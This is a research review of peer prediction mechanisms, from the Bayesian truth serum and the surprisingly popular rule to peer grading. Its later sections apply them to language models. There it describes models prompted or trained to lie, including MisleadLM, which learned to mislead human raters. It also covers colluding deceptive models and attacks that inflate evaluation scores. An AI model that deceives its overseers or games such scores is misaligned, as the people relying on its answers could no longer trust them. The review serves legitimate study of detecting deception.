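The statement removed almost all of the exaggeration in one study and less than half of it in the other. Weaver and Prelec suggest that different instructions may explain this. Their groups were also small, with about 28 people in each, so the difference between 44% and 47% has a standard error of about 13 points, and considerable exaggeration could have remained. In Barrage and Lee's study, warning people that others tend to exaggerate worked just as well, and the statement about honesty affected only women and inexperienced participants.

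In a survey published in 2012, John, Loewenstein and Prelec asked psychologists about ten questionable research practices. They told one group that the truth serum rewards truthful answers and linked to Prelec's paper. Since the survey was anonymous, they made the payments to charities. Lehmann reports that this group admitted to slightly more of the practices than the control group. People rarely confess to things they haven't done, so the extra admissions were probably true. But the truth serum's guarantee requires everyone to be honest, and the researchers expected some people to lie, since they also asked what share of offenders would admit to their behavior.

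In a 2022 study by Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic, the statement and payments based on the truth serum made no difference to answers about health, well-being and knowledge of languages, probably because people had no reason to lie and were already answering honestly for a flat fee. When the researchers selected one of the answers in advance, more people chose it, but this effect was slightly weaker among those who had heard the statement.

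Results on moral and philosophical opinions are less consistent. Lehmann describes one experiment in which the statement changed the answers to four of seven philosophical questions, and a follow-up with different questions in which it had no effect.

### The statement or the score?

Most of these studies combined a statement with real scores, so it is hard to tell which one influenced people. In Weaver and Prelec's donation experiment, it cannot have been the scores. Participants voted before seeing any score for their vote. Votes in favor were surprisingly common, so they scored 0.35, while votes against scored −0.10. Yet people voted in favor less often after hearing about the formula, even though it gave those votes the higher score.

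Frank and colleagues found similar evidence in experiments from 2017. They asked people online to flip coins and roll dice, and paid them extra for reporting heads and high numbers. One group read that an algorithm developed at MIT could detect truth telling, and that the top-scoring third of participants would receive an extra 50 cents. Another group read the same text and also saw their scores after each report. The text reduced false reports, but showing people their scores added little.

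The formula could not have rewarded honesty about coin flips. One person's flip doesn't help predict another's, so stochastic relevance fails. Lehmann points out that participants didn't even have a reason to flip the coin.

The best evidence that scores can work without a statement comes from an experiment by Weaver and Prelec. They told 27 people only that their pay would depend on their own answers and those of earlier participants. After each item, the 27 saw what either answer would have paid. Overall, they claimed to recognize 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% for the earlier control group and 13% for the earlier group that had also heard the statement. But they improved over time, and in the last quarter of the survey they claimed fewer invented items than either group, although only the difference from the control group was significant.

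This experiment was small, and its participants could not affect one another's payments. Weaver and Prelec had fixed the payments in advance, using data from earlier participants who had mostly been honest, so a new participant could only discover that claiming to know unfamiliar names lost money. The Halloween players also learned from their payments, but those changed with their partners' reports, so they learned that agreeing paid better than honesty. People can therefore learn either honesty or collusion from feedback, depending on whether the other respondents are already honest.

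### Must respondents understand the rule?

Lehmann concludes from his review that nobody should use these mechanisms in science, policy or business yet, because the evidence for them is "sparse and weak". He mainly blames their complexity, because a payment rule cannot influence participants who don't understand how their reports affect their pay, and an experiment with such participants cannot test the rule. He recommends simpler mechanisms and larger randomized trials that compare them with just asking people, which he says usually works well.

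He also finds problems in how researchers run these experiments. Many pay a bonus only to the highest scorers, as in Weaver and Prelec's first experiment. This changes the incentives because a participant then needs an unusually high score instead of a good average. In at least six of the studies he reviews, participants did barely better than random guessing, so they had little knowledge that a payment could lead them to reveal.

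A payment method can appear to work because participants misunderstand it. In 2020, Ahlstrom-Vij compared ordinary prediction markets with markets that settled on their own last price. Both estimated the share of black balls in an urn equally well. But very few participants passed a comprehension test on the instructions, and Lehmann suspects that they may not have noticed how the two kinds of market differed.

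Weaver and Prelec defend keeping the formula from respondents. They argue that respondents only need to believe that honesty pays on average, and that a full explanation might confuse them or encourage them to game the system. People also answer honestly under proper scoring rules without knowing how to calculate a logarithm. Lehmann replies that if only belief matters, it makes no difference whether anyone calculates the scores. A successful experiment would then be evidence that telling people honesty pays makes them more honest, but not that the scoring mechanism does.

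The experiments partly support both positions. The rule in the first Halloween game was about as simple as peer prediction can be, and 79% of those who took the quiz passed it. These players understood the payments well enough to exploit them, so a simple rule does not by itself produce honesty. But participants in the peer betting studies received a full explanation and still worked harder and admitted more. According to Lehmann, however, participants in the second of these studies rated their own understanding lower than those with flat pay did, and a closely related Bayesian market had no effect on honesty in a separate study. Understanding the payments seems to help most when participants cannot learn what others are doing, or when agreeing on an uninformative answer earns them nothing, as in peer betting.

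### Is it true that honesty pays?

A principal who uses a proper scoring rule can truthfully tell respondents that honesty maximizes their average pay. Under the Bayesian truth serum, this is true only if the other respondents are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs hold. It would be false, for example, for the vegetarian diner whose food came from a separate cook.

In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, the statement that honesty pays would have been false for one group. These people earned ten cents per claim and had heard nothing about the truth serum, but Weaver and Prelec calculated their scores as well. Many of them exaggerated, more than the group had predicted. Claiming to know an invented item would have earned them an average score of 0.23, compared with 0.08 for admitting ignorance. Among those who had heard that honesty pays, claiming an invented item scored below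 −0.9. Telling people that honesty pays can therefore help make it true, because honesty is more likely to pay when people believe the statement and answer honestly.

This does not always happen. Lehmann cites a 2019 study by Zhou and colleagues that used the truth serum for experts' forecasts of energy prices. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% scored well, as did those who predicted 51% or more, but those who predicted 26% to 50% had negative scores. An expert who expected a 40% rise would have earned more by naming a much smaller or much larger one.

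Lehmann thinks the unqualified promise may be deceptive and compares it to the *bogus pipeline*, in which psychologists attach participants to a fake lie detector. Weaver and Prelec themselves call the bogus pipeline ethically objectionable, and their instructions were more careful than an outright promise, telling participants that they were "most likely to maximize" their earnings by answering truthfully. A principal could instead say that honesty pays best as long as others are honest, which is closer to what the theorems prove. Lehmann warns that if researchers keep making the stronger claim, respondents may discover that it is not quite true and stop trusting the instructions.

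## Do the scores identify the right answers and the better respondents?

A principal can also use scores that don't affect anyone's pay to find out which answer is correct or which respondents know most. A score that rewards honesty on average may do this poorly. With four restaurants, for example, the determinant mechanism nearly always gives honest diners a score of zero, so the principal usually cannot tell them from diners who ignored their food. Conversely, if students grade honestly, the distance between a student's grades and the class average measures her accuracy well, but paying her by that distance gives her a reason to guess the average.

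### The surprisingly popular answer

The Bayesian truth serum rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same comparison to choose between answers. Everyone votes and predicts how the others will vote. The *surprisingly popular* rule selects the answer whose share of the vote is larger than respondents predicted on average.

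One question was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city. The capital is Harrisburg, and people who knew this also expected to be in the minority. Most of the same group correctly said that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina.

A common remedy for mistaken majorities is to give more weight to confident voters. Prelec and colleagues show with a model of the two questions that this cannot always work. In the model, if Philadelphia is not the capital, 2/3 of people vote yes, and if it is, 20/21 do. For Columbia, the shares are 1/6 and 2/3. Everyone knows these figures and starts with a 7/12 chance that Philadelphia is the capital and a 1/3 chance that Columbia is. Bayes' rule then gives:

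| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no method that uses only these can get both right. But the predictions differ. "Yes" gets fewer votes than predicted for Philadelphia and more than predicted for Columbia, so the rule gives the correct answer both times.

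### When the rule finds the truth

For questions with two answers, Prelec and colleagues prove that the correct one always gets more votes than predicted, under certain assumptions:

1. People vote for an answer if their evidence makes it likely enough. An answer therefore gets more votes if it is correct than it would if it were wrong.
2. Respondents are unsure which of these situations they are in, so their predictions lie between the two shares.
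3. The correct answer actually gets the larger share, so the average prediction is too low.

The proof assumes a very large crowd in which some people vote for the wrong answer, but it does not require the majority to be right. It also assumes that respondents share a prior, that their evidence is independent given the truth, and that they know how the votes would split whichever answer were true.

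With three or more answers, several can be more common than predicted. Prelec and colleagues then divide each answer's share by the share people expected before they had any evidence of their own, which the principal can work out from the predictions. At a badly run restaurant, this gives 0.60/0.20 = 3 for "bad" and 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 for "good". The first number is six times the second, and diners who ate badly also give six times as much probability to the truth, that the restaurant is badly run, as those who ate well (0.6 against 0.1). The calculation therefore identifies the better-informed respondents as well as the right answer, provided that the people who choose an answer always give it more probability than anyone else does.

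The rule can fail if people don't know how others form their opinions. Suppose 90% of respondents know that the capital of South Carolina is Columbia, while the other 10% have read on a website that it is Charleston. All are asked whether Columbia is the capital. The website's readers correctly predict that 10% will answer "no". The others have never heard of the website and predict 2%. The average prediction is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%, so "no" is surprisingly popular, and the rule overturns a correct majority of 90%. The votes and predictions alone are not enough to tell whether a small minority has better information or has believed a false rumor.

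Less precise predictions do little harm. Respondents who find the task too hard and predict an even split only pull the result toward the majority's answer. But someone who wants a particular answer to win can help it by predicting few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying respondents according to the Bayesian truth serum.

### How well it works on real questions

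Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. On items where they also asked people how confident they were, it made 24% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

Errors fell by 48% on the state capital questions but by only 14% on the general knowledge questions. On most of these general knowledge questions, people predicted a nearly even split, so the rule's answer rarely differed from the majority's.

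The art prices show how the surprisingly popular rule can correct a shared bias. Most artworks are cheap, so people who don't recognize a piece sensibly guess a low price. When an artwork was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Under the rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough for a high valuation.

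These questions all had answers that somebody could already know. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, tested the rule on future events. Students predicted 216 American football games, online workers predicted 110 races in the 2018 US elections, and a group of mostly basketball and betting enthusiasts predicted 465 basketball games. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions. "High scorers" are those who did best on a test of relevant knowledge.

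| | Majority | Weighted by confidence | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 53.9 | 55.6 | 51.4 |
| Football, high scorers | 59.0 | 59.7 | 60.2 |
| Elections, all workers | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Elections, high scorers | 79.6 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| Basketball, all participants | 65.9 | 65.5 | 67.3 |

The rule did best in all three groups of knowledgeable people, but it beat the majority by only 2.5 football games (a tie counted as half), 3.5 elections and 6.5 basketball games. Rutchick and colleagues call their findings inconclusive. The statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight beat the rule in all three studies. Choosing people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics worked less well than choosing high scorers, since the rule got only 71.8% of the elections right with their answers. The gains may have been small because sports fans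 who disagree with the majority seldom know anything as decisive as the name of the real capital.

Accounts of an earlier football study conflict. *Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) reports that the surprisingly popular method beat every alternative, including the majority of self-described experts. Rutchick and colleagues write that the majority did better in the same study.

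The rule counts every vote equally, whether the voter knows the answer or is guessing. *Hidden Experts in the Crowd* (Wilkening, Martinie and Howe, 2022) developed a version that uses how confident people are in their answers and what they predict others will forecast. It gave more weight to well-informed people than the original did.

### Finding the better forecasters

If the same people answer many questions, the principal can look for good forecasters first and then rely on their answers. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tried this on 14 existing sets of forecasts and judgments. They ranked people by each of five scores: the determinant mechanism, correlated agreement, the peer truth serum, surrogate scores and proxy scores. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of the top 10% of people, or of the top ten people if that was more.

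On the error scale used, a perfect forecast scores 0 and always saying 50% scores 0.5. Across the 14 sets, the selected forecasters' averages had a mean error of 0.22 to 0.23, depending on the score. The average of all forecasters had an error of 0.29. An extremized average and a statistical model that estimated the answers directly both had errors of about 0.32.

Seven of the sets came from Prelec and colleagues' experiments, so Wang and colleagues could also try a method based on surprising popularity. It doubles the average forecast and subtracts the average prediction of other people's forecasts. Its mean error on these sets was 0.42, compared with 0.32 to 0.34 for the selected forecasters. Unlike the peer scores, which need many answers from each person, this method can work with a single question.

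The choice of score made little difference. About half of the people in the top 30% under one score were in the top 30% under all five, and 60% of those were among the most accurate 30%. This result is surprising for the determinant mechanism and correlated agreement, because both give a forecaster who is always wrong the same score as one who is always right. They can identify accurate people only if most informed forecasters do better than chance.

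Selection brought little improvement in three sets where most people had made fewer than 40 forecasts. In one of the two sets on art prices, it raised the error from 0.47 to between 0.52 and 0.54, which is worse than always saying 50%. The shared bias toward low prices may explain this, since people with the same bias agree with one another and earn high peer scores. Wang and colleagues warn against using the method when forecasters have discussed the questions or are computer programs trained on similar data.

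Wang and colleagues scored people on the same forecasts that they then averaged. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* instead tested whether peer-based scores could pick out people whose later forecasts would be accurate. Small groups and even single forecasters chosen this way came close to the accuracy of much larger crowds.

Peer scores can be more reliable than scores based on outcomes when there are few questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and Ana forecasts 0.7 while Ben forecasts 0.5. Ana's forecast is better, but there is a 30% chance that the event does not happen and Ben gets the higher quadratic score. If the principal scores them against the crowd's average forecast instead, Ana gets the higher score whenever that average is above 0.6. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* uses simulations to show when scoring against a crowd's forecast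 measures skill with less error than scoring against a single outcome.

A principal who already knows some of the outcomes can combine peer-based scores with scores on resolved questions. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock (2023) did this in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters*, but got different results in two datasets.

### Can a peer score serve as a grade?

A score can misjudge some individuals and still select a useful group of forecasters, but a teacher who grades students on how well they mark one another's work needs a more accurate score. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, point out that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They say a mechanism has *measurement integrity* if its scores reliably reflect the quality of each person's reports. A teacher might need the scores only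 to separate the better half of the class from the worse half, or might need them to rank all the students or show how far apart they are.

Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 500 students who each marked four submissions per assignment on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in effort, and some were stricter than others, but all reported their honest opinions. The researchers compared each student's total payment with her squared errors over up to 15 assignments.

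The simplest method did extremely well. It scored students by the squared distance between their marks and the average mark for each submission, and with enough assignments these scores matched their true errors almost perfectly. Most mechanisms with stronger incentive guarantees did worse than plain output agreement:

- The peer truth serum was a poor guide to accuracy. It pays much more for matching on a rare mark, so a student's total depends heavily on which submissions she happens to receive. In the simulated classes, a submission was about 30 times as likely to deserve a 7 as a 3.
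- Correlated agreement also did poorly. The principal had too few marks to estimate well which pairs of marks tend to occur together.
- The determinant mechanism would have paid every student zero. With 11 possible marks, it needs two students to mark at least 22 of the same submissions, and in these classes two students rarely had even two in common. It did not measure quality particularly well even after Burrell and Schoenebeck changed the setting to make it usable.

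The simplest method works less well once students adjust their marking in response to it. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated classes of 100 and changed one student's strategy at a time to see whether her rank improved. A student could reliably improve her rank by moving her marks halfway toward the expected mark of 7, for example by giving a 5 to a submission she thought deserved a 3. If most of the class gave 10 to everything, she could improve her rank by doing the same.

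The best compromise came from adding a statistical model of grading to a mechanism from Schoenebeck and Yu. For any two marks, let *r* be how many times as likely they are to occur on the same submission as on two different ones. A student earns

1 + ln *r*(shared) − *r*(different)

where *r*(shared) is for her mark and a peer's on the same submission, and *r*(different) is for their marks on two different submissions. If the principal knows *r*, honest students earn the mutual information between their marks on average. Counting how often each pair of marks occurs gives a poor estimate of *r* in a small class. Burrell and Schoenebeck instead used a model in which each student has her own bias and reliability, and calculated *r* from that. The resulting payments ranked students better than output agreement usually did, and almost none of the dishonest strategies they tried raised a student's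 rank.

Burrell and Schoenebeck found a similar pattern in marks from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. The five mechanisms that ranked students best were the same as in the simulations, though the results were much noisier. But they treated the course's final grades as the truth, and some of those grades had been set by an algorithm that used the students' own marks. This may have favored methods that reward closeness to the average. They also left out signals that take little effort to notice, such as spelling. If most students judged submissions by spelling, the average mark would reflect it too, and a careful grader could look like one of the worst in the class.

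## Can these schemes evaluate and train language models?

Most of the mechanisms described so far compare short answers, such as "good" or a mark out of ten. Two written reviews of the same restaurant will almost never match word for word, so a principal needs another way to compare them. A language model can provide one, because it assigns a probability to any text by predicting each word from the words before it.

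### Scoring free text

To score Ana's review against Ben's, the principal has the model estimate the probability of Ben's review twice, once with Ana's review in front of it and once without. Ana earns

ln *P*(Ben's text | Ana's text) − ln *P*(Ben's text)

If Ana's complaint about cold soup raises a language model's probability for the word "lukewarm" at some point in Ben's review from 1% to 5%, that word adds ln 5 = 1.61 to her score. With one-word reports and correct probabilities, honest diners would earn an average of 0.028, the mutual information between their reports. Lu and colleagues introduced this use of language models in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), and one of their versions first splits reviews into separate statements.

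### Retraining a model that lies

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts the source-target-expert mechanism to evaluate and train language models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model acts as the expert. Each answer serves as the source for every other answer, and the source earns the same difference of logarithms as Ana. Before each of its two estimates, the expert sees the target's answers to three earlier questions. Before the estimate that uses the source's answer, it also sees the source's answers to those questions, so it can learn how the two sets of answers are related. Qiu and colleagues drop the factor of 3 from the original payment rule to make the scores steadier, but this loses the guarantee about the group's total pay.

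Their first theorem is that, with a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof again uses the data-processing inequality.

The second theorem lets the models have different priors, drawn independently from the same population. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can gain more than *ε* by lying, if the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

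[16(*I* + *L*)/*ε*] × ln[(*I* + *L*)/*ε* + *A*/*δ*]

Here *I* limits how far one answer can shift the logarithm of another answer's probability, *L* limits how far these logarithms differ between priors, *A* is the number of possible answers, and *δ* is the chance that the guarantee fails. With *I* = *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.1, *δ* = 0.05 and four possible answers, the formula requires almost 1,500 participants and as many experts. If the answer can be any text of up to 1,024 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem cannot explain its success.

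For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy. They first trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behavior) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Then they trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer score in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters.

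This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the 1-to-10 grades a model judge gave each answer, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The task was easier than it may sound because the answers came from four copies of the original Llama model, only one of which had instructions to deceive. The scores only had to separate lies from honest answers, and the retrained model could recover by imitating what it would have said before it learned to lie. The same training had little effect on models that nobody had taught to deceive, so there is no sign that it made an honest model more accurate.

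Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to raise accuracy in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*. Three small models solved a mathematics problem in turn, each seeing the earlier solutions, and the last solution served as the reference. The researchers measured how much each earlier solution raised the reference's log probability. If the increase was *r*, they trained the model that wrote the solution on it with a weight of 1/(1 + exp(*r*/3)). They trained the last model on its own solution as usual. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems, and ordinary self-training did not account for the gains.

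It is less clear that the peer scores did. The weight is 0.5 for a solution that gives no information about the reference and 0.27 for one with *r* = 3. Feng and colleagues describe the larger updates as corrections. But training a model on its own solution makes it more likely to repeat that solution, so the formula reinforces the least informative solutions most, whereas peer prediction would reinforce them least.

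### Can a small model catch a larger one?

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether peer scores reveal which participants are lying. All participants in a test were copies of one model, some told to be honest and others to deceive. Model judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scores predicted honesty better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and they still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

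The researchers explain this pattern by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the answer alone, so a witness has little effect on her judgment. A less capable juror relies more on the witness, so an honest witness helps her a lot and a dishonest one misleads her badly.

Their appendix gives a less tidy picture. It reports how often the honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy:

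| Expert | Participants with 7 billion parameters | Participants with 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM, 0.36 billion | 78.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 67.3% | 57.8% |

The smallest experts did best with the large participants, as expected from the juror story. But the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than chance with those participants, while the next size up did almost as well as the small ones. With the small participants, the best expert was 14 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing an expert by testing several on questions with known answers. A principal can do this only if some of the questions have known answers.

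An honest answer can also be wrong. When Qiu and colleagues averaged scores within each subject, the correlation with accuracy was 0.50 overall, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. For individual answers, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. The researchers attribute the low figures to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome, which can shrink a correlation but cannot turn a positive one negative.

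### Do prompted lies stand in for strategic ones?

The theorems are about participants who choose their reports to earn the highest score. In most of these tests, the deceptive participants were only told to give false but extremely convincing answers. They did not know about the expert and never learned which lies earned high scores. The tests therefore show how the score treats ordinary falsehoods, but not how it treats those a strategic participant would look for, which help to predict its peers' answers.

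Qiu and colleagues partly address this by testing MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people, without being told to, when Wen and colleagues trained it on human feedback in 2024. Small experts again identified it effectively. But MisleadLM had learned to win approval from human evaluators, and the methods that fool people can differ from those that raise a peer score.

The theorems also don't cover collusion. In the appendix, the researchers varied how many of four participants were told to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive participants scored higher. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, a participant that switched from deception to honesty still gained on average, whatever the others did. But when three of the four were deceptive, the scores no longer clearly showed which participant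 was honest.

Even these were not real coalitions, because the deceptive participants did not plan their lies together. Two models that invent falsehoods separately will often contradict each other. If they had agreed on one false answer and the reasoning behind it, each model's answer would have been more useful for predicting the other's.

Long answers offer another way to raise the score. The participants wrote out their reasoning, typically in 300 to 1,000 words, and the expert had to predict all of it. Qiu and colleagues consider this an advantage because the score can then reflect the reasoning as well as the conclusion. But most of the score then depends on wording. A participant could gain by writing in a style that helps the expert predict its peers' phrasing, much as students could gain by agreeing on spelling.

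### Asking whether two texts have the same source

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, ask a language model whether two texts seem to be about the same source, such as the same news article, rather than predict every word. The score is the share of pairs with the same source that the model recognizes, plus the share of mismatched pairs that it rejects, minus one. If the model recognizes 90% of the former and rejects 80% of the latter, the score is 0.7.

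This estimates *total-variation information*, which is half the sum of the absolute values in the Delta matrix. For our diners, it would be 0.08. Like Shannon's measure, it obeys the data-processing inequality, but it never exceeds 1, which makes large values easier to verify. Robertson and Koyejo prove that a method that only counts how often pairs of reports repeat in a sample of *N* cannot reliably certify more than about ln(2*kN*²) units of Shannon information, where 1/*k* is the allowed chance of error. With 100 pairs and *k* = 20, the limit is 12.9 units, and each further unit requires 65% more pairs. For total variation, the limit is 1 − 1/(2*kN*²), which is almost the maximum. A language model reads the texts instead of counting repetitions, so the theorem gives a reason to prefer this measure but doesn't guarantee that the model estimates it well.

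The researchers tested the method on translations, summaries and peer reviews by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They gave it about 30 instructions for each type of text, some asking for faithful work and others for distortion or minimal effort. They measured how often a pair of faithful texts scored higher than a pair with one bad text, where 0.5 is chance. This rate was between 0.70 and 0.77 in all nine sets of translations and summaries, but only 0.54 for peer reviews.

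They also tried four attacks on summaries of Reddit posts, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or adding a row of X's. The new method's detection score fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. A judge that could see the original post scored 0.66 without the attacks and between 0.54 and 0.67 with them. Two of the attacks barely affected the judge, and part of the new method's advantage over it existed without any attack.

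The attacks added no information, yet all four raised the average information score. The inequality applies to the true measure, but attacks can still inflate the model's estimate of it. The peer review scores have a similar problem. Faithful reviews by GPT-4o-mini scored 0.90 and low-effort ones 0.89, while reviews by human experts scored 0.82. The other reviews in the comparison all came from GPT-4o-mini, which may have made its own reviews look more informative. Robertson and Koyejo did not test texts written to maximize overlap with other texts about the same source, for example by listing as many details as possible. They warn that the score measures shared information, not correctness.

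*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores on seven datasets. Each score measures a text against a reference, such as another review of the same paper. The researchers tested whether each score agreed with human ratings, fell when they removed information from the text, and stayed level when they only made the text sound better. Their own variant of total variation splits the reference into separate statements and checks whether the text supports each one. It then subtracts the text's support for statements taken from an unrelated reference.

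| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Loss of information missed, of 37 tests | Raised by manipulation, of 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four model judges | 0.21 to 0.63 | 4 to 10 | 18 to 26 |
| Shannon information, word by word | 0.11 to 0.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Total variation, whole texts | 0.04 to 0.29 | 15 | 0 |
| Total variation, statements | 0.20 to 0.47 | 3 | 0 |

The judges agreed best with people but were also the easiest to fool. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the manipulation tests as a judge and none when it answered the questions for the total-variation scores, so the difference came from what the model was asked.

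A noisy or insensitive score can easily pass a manipulation test, because it passes if it doesn't rise significantly. This may explain part of the result for whole texts, since that score also missed 15 losses of information. The result for the statement version is more convincing because that version missed only three. However, all the manipulations were fixed in advance, and Xu and colleagues recommend further tests in which an adversary searches for changes that raise the score.

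They also prove a bound for imperfect estimates. Manipulation cannot raise the true information, so if the expected score is always within *ε* of it, manipulation can raise the expected score by at most 2*ε*. This condition must also hold for manipulated texts, which may be unlike any on which the model has been reliable.

Scoring individual statements can also help combine several documents. In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, Jiang et al. (2026) split a draft summary into claims, record whether each source supports each claim, and use a multi-task mechanism to find unreliable sources. Removing those sources before rewriting the summary improved its accuracy.

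### Models that learned from the same data

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies.

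*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests overlapping training data, similar designs and similar training on human feedback as causes. Some models may also have seen the outcomes of some questions during training, so the correlations do not isolate the effect of shared data.

Choosing peers from different families of models helps only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the probability is

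*pq* + *ρ*√[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)]

Two models that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are independent, and 4.2% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.36. The researchers tested 15 models by reading their judgments from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the judgments, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

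A principal without an answer key can detect some shared errors by checking each model's answers for contradictions. If two models both accept that 61 is larger than 72 and that 61 is smaller than 72, they share at least one error. But if both accept only that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

Shared training data violates only some of the assumptions behind peer scoring. It may make a common prior more realistic, and Qiu and colleagues' first theorem allows the participants' answers to be related in any way. In that theorem, however, an honest answer is whatever the model believes, even if it and all its peers have learned the same falsehood. Shared training data is a more serious problem for mechanisms that use agreement to estimate accuracy, such as surrogate scoring rules, because they assume that errors are independent given the true answer.

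Training on peer scores could also teach models to repeat popular beliefs instead of thinking. Suppose that half of a set of yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes". All the models know the popular answer to each question, which is right 80% of the time. A model that works out its own answer is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of everyone else's and of the popular answer. If the score is the mutual information between two models' answers, they can expect:

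| | Peer works it out | Peer gives the popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model works it out | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Model gives the popular answer | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Both kinds of agreement are stable, but agreeing on the popular answer scores three times as high. The popular answer is a signal that models can agree on with little effort, like the length of an essay, and models that share training data have many such signals. None of the studies of correlated errors tested what happens when models train on peer scores, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often models would learn to follow it.

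### Replacing the peer with a second answer

Robertson (2026), in *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers*, proposes doing without other models altogether. A principal can ask one model the same question twice without letting it remember the first answer, which is hard to do with a person. In the simpler of two versions, the principal does the following:

1. He asks the model a randomly chosen question and records the answer.
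2. He asks the same question again. If the second answer is different, the model loses a dollar and the process stops.
3. If the answers match, he asks other randomly chosen questions until one gets the same answer as the first. The model earns the number of these extra questions minus one.

The design resembles Aznag and colleagues' method of asking questions until an answer repeats, but here all the answers come from one model. The model that works out yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy gives two matching answers with probability 0.82. When they match, it needs two extra questions on average to find another match, which earns a dollar. Its average payment is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. A model that answers at random earns 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. One that always says "yes" finds a match at once and also earns nothing.

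Robertson proves that the average payment equals a measure of how much the answer reveals about which question the principal asked. In a second version, the average payment equals Shannon's measure of this information. Comparing the 90%-accurate model with an equally accurate peer would give 0.22 units of Shannon information, while the second version gives 0.37 because it does not count the peer's errors against the model. With *m* possible answers, the first version needs at most *m* + 2 answers on average, though a single case has no upper limit.

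For free text, a second model, the critic, sorts all possible answers into separate groups, and answers in the same group count as the same. The critic receives the same reward as the first model. Robertson proves that honest answers and a critic that keeps all the useful distinctions form an equilibrium with the highest possible reward. The proof assumes that repeated answers to a question are independent and that neither model changes its strategy during the process. Robertson reports no experiments.

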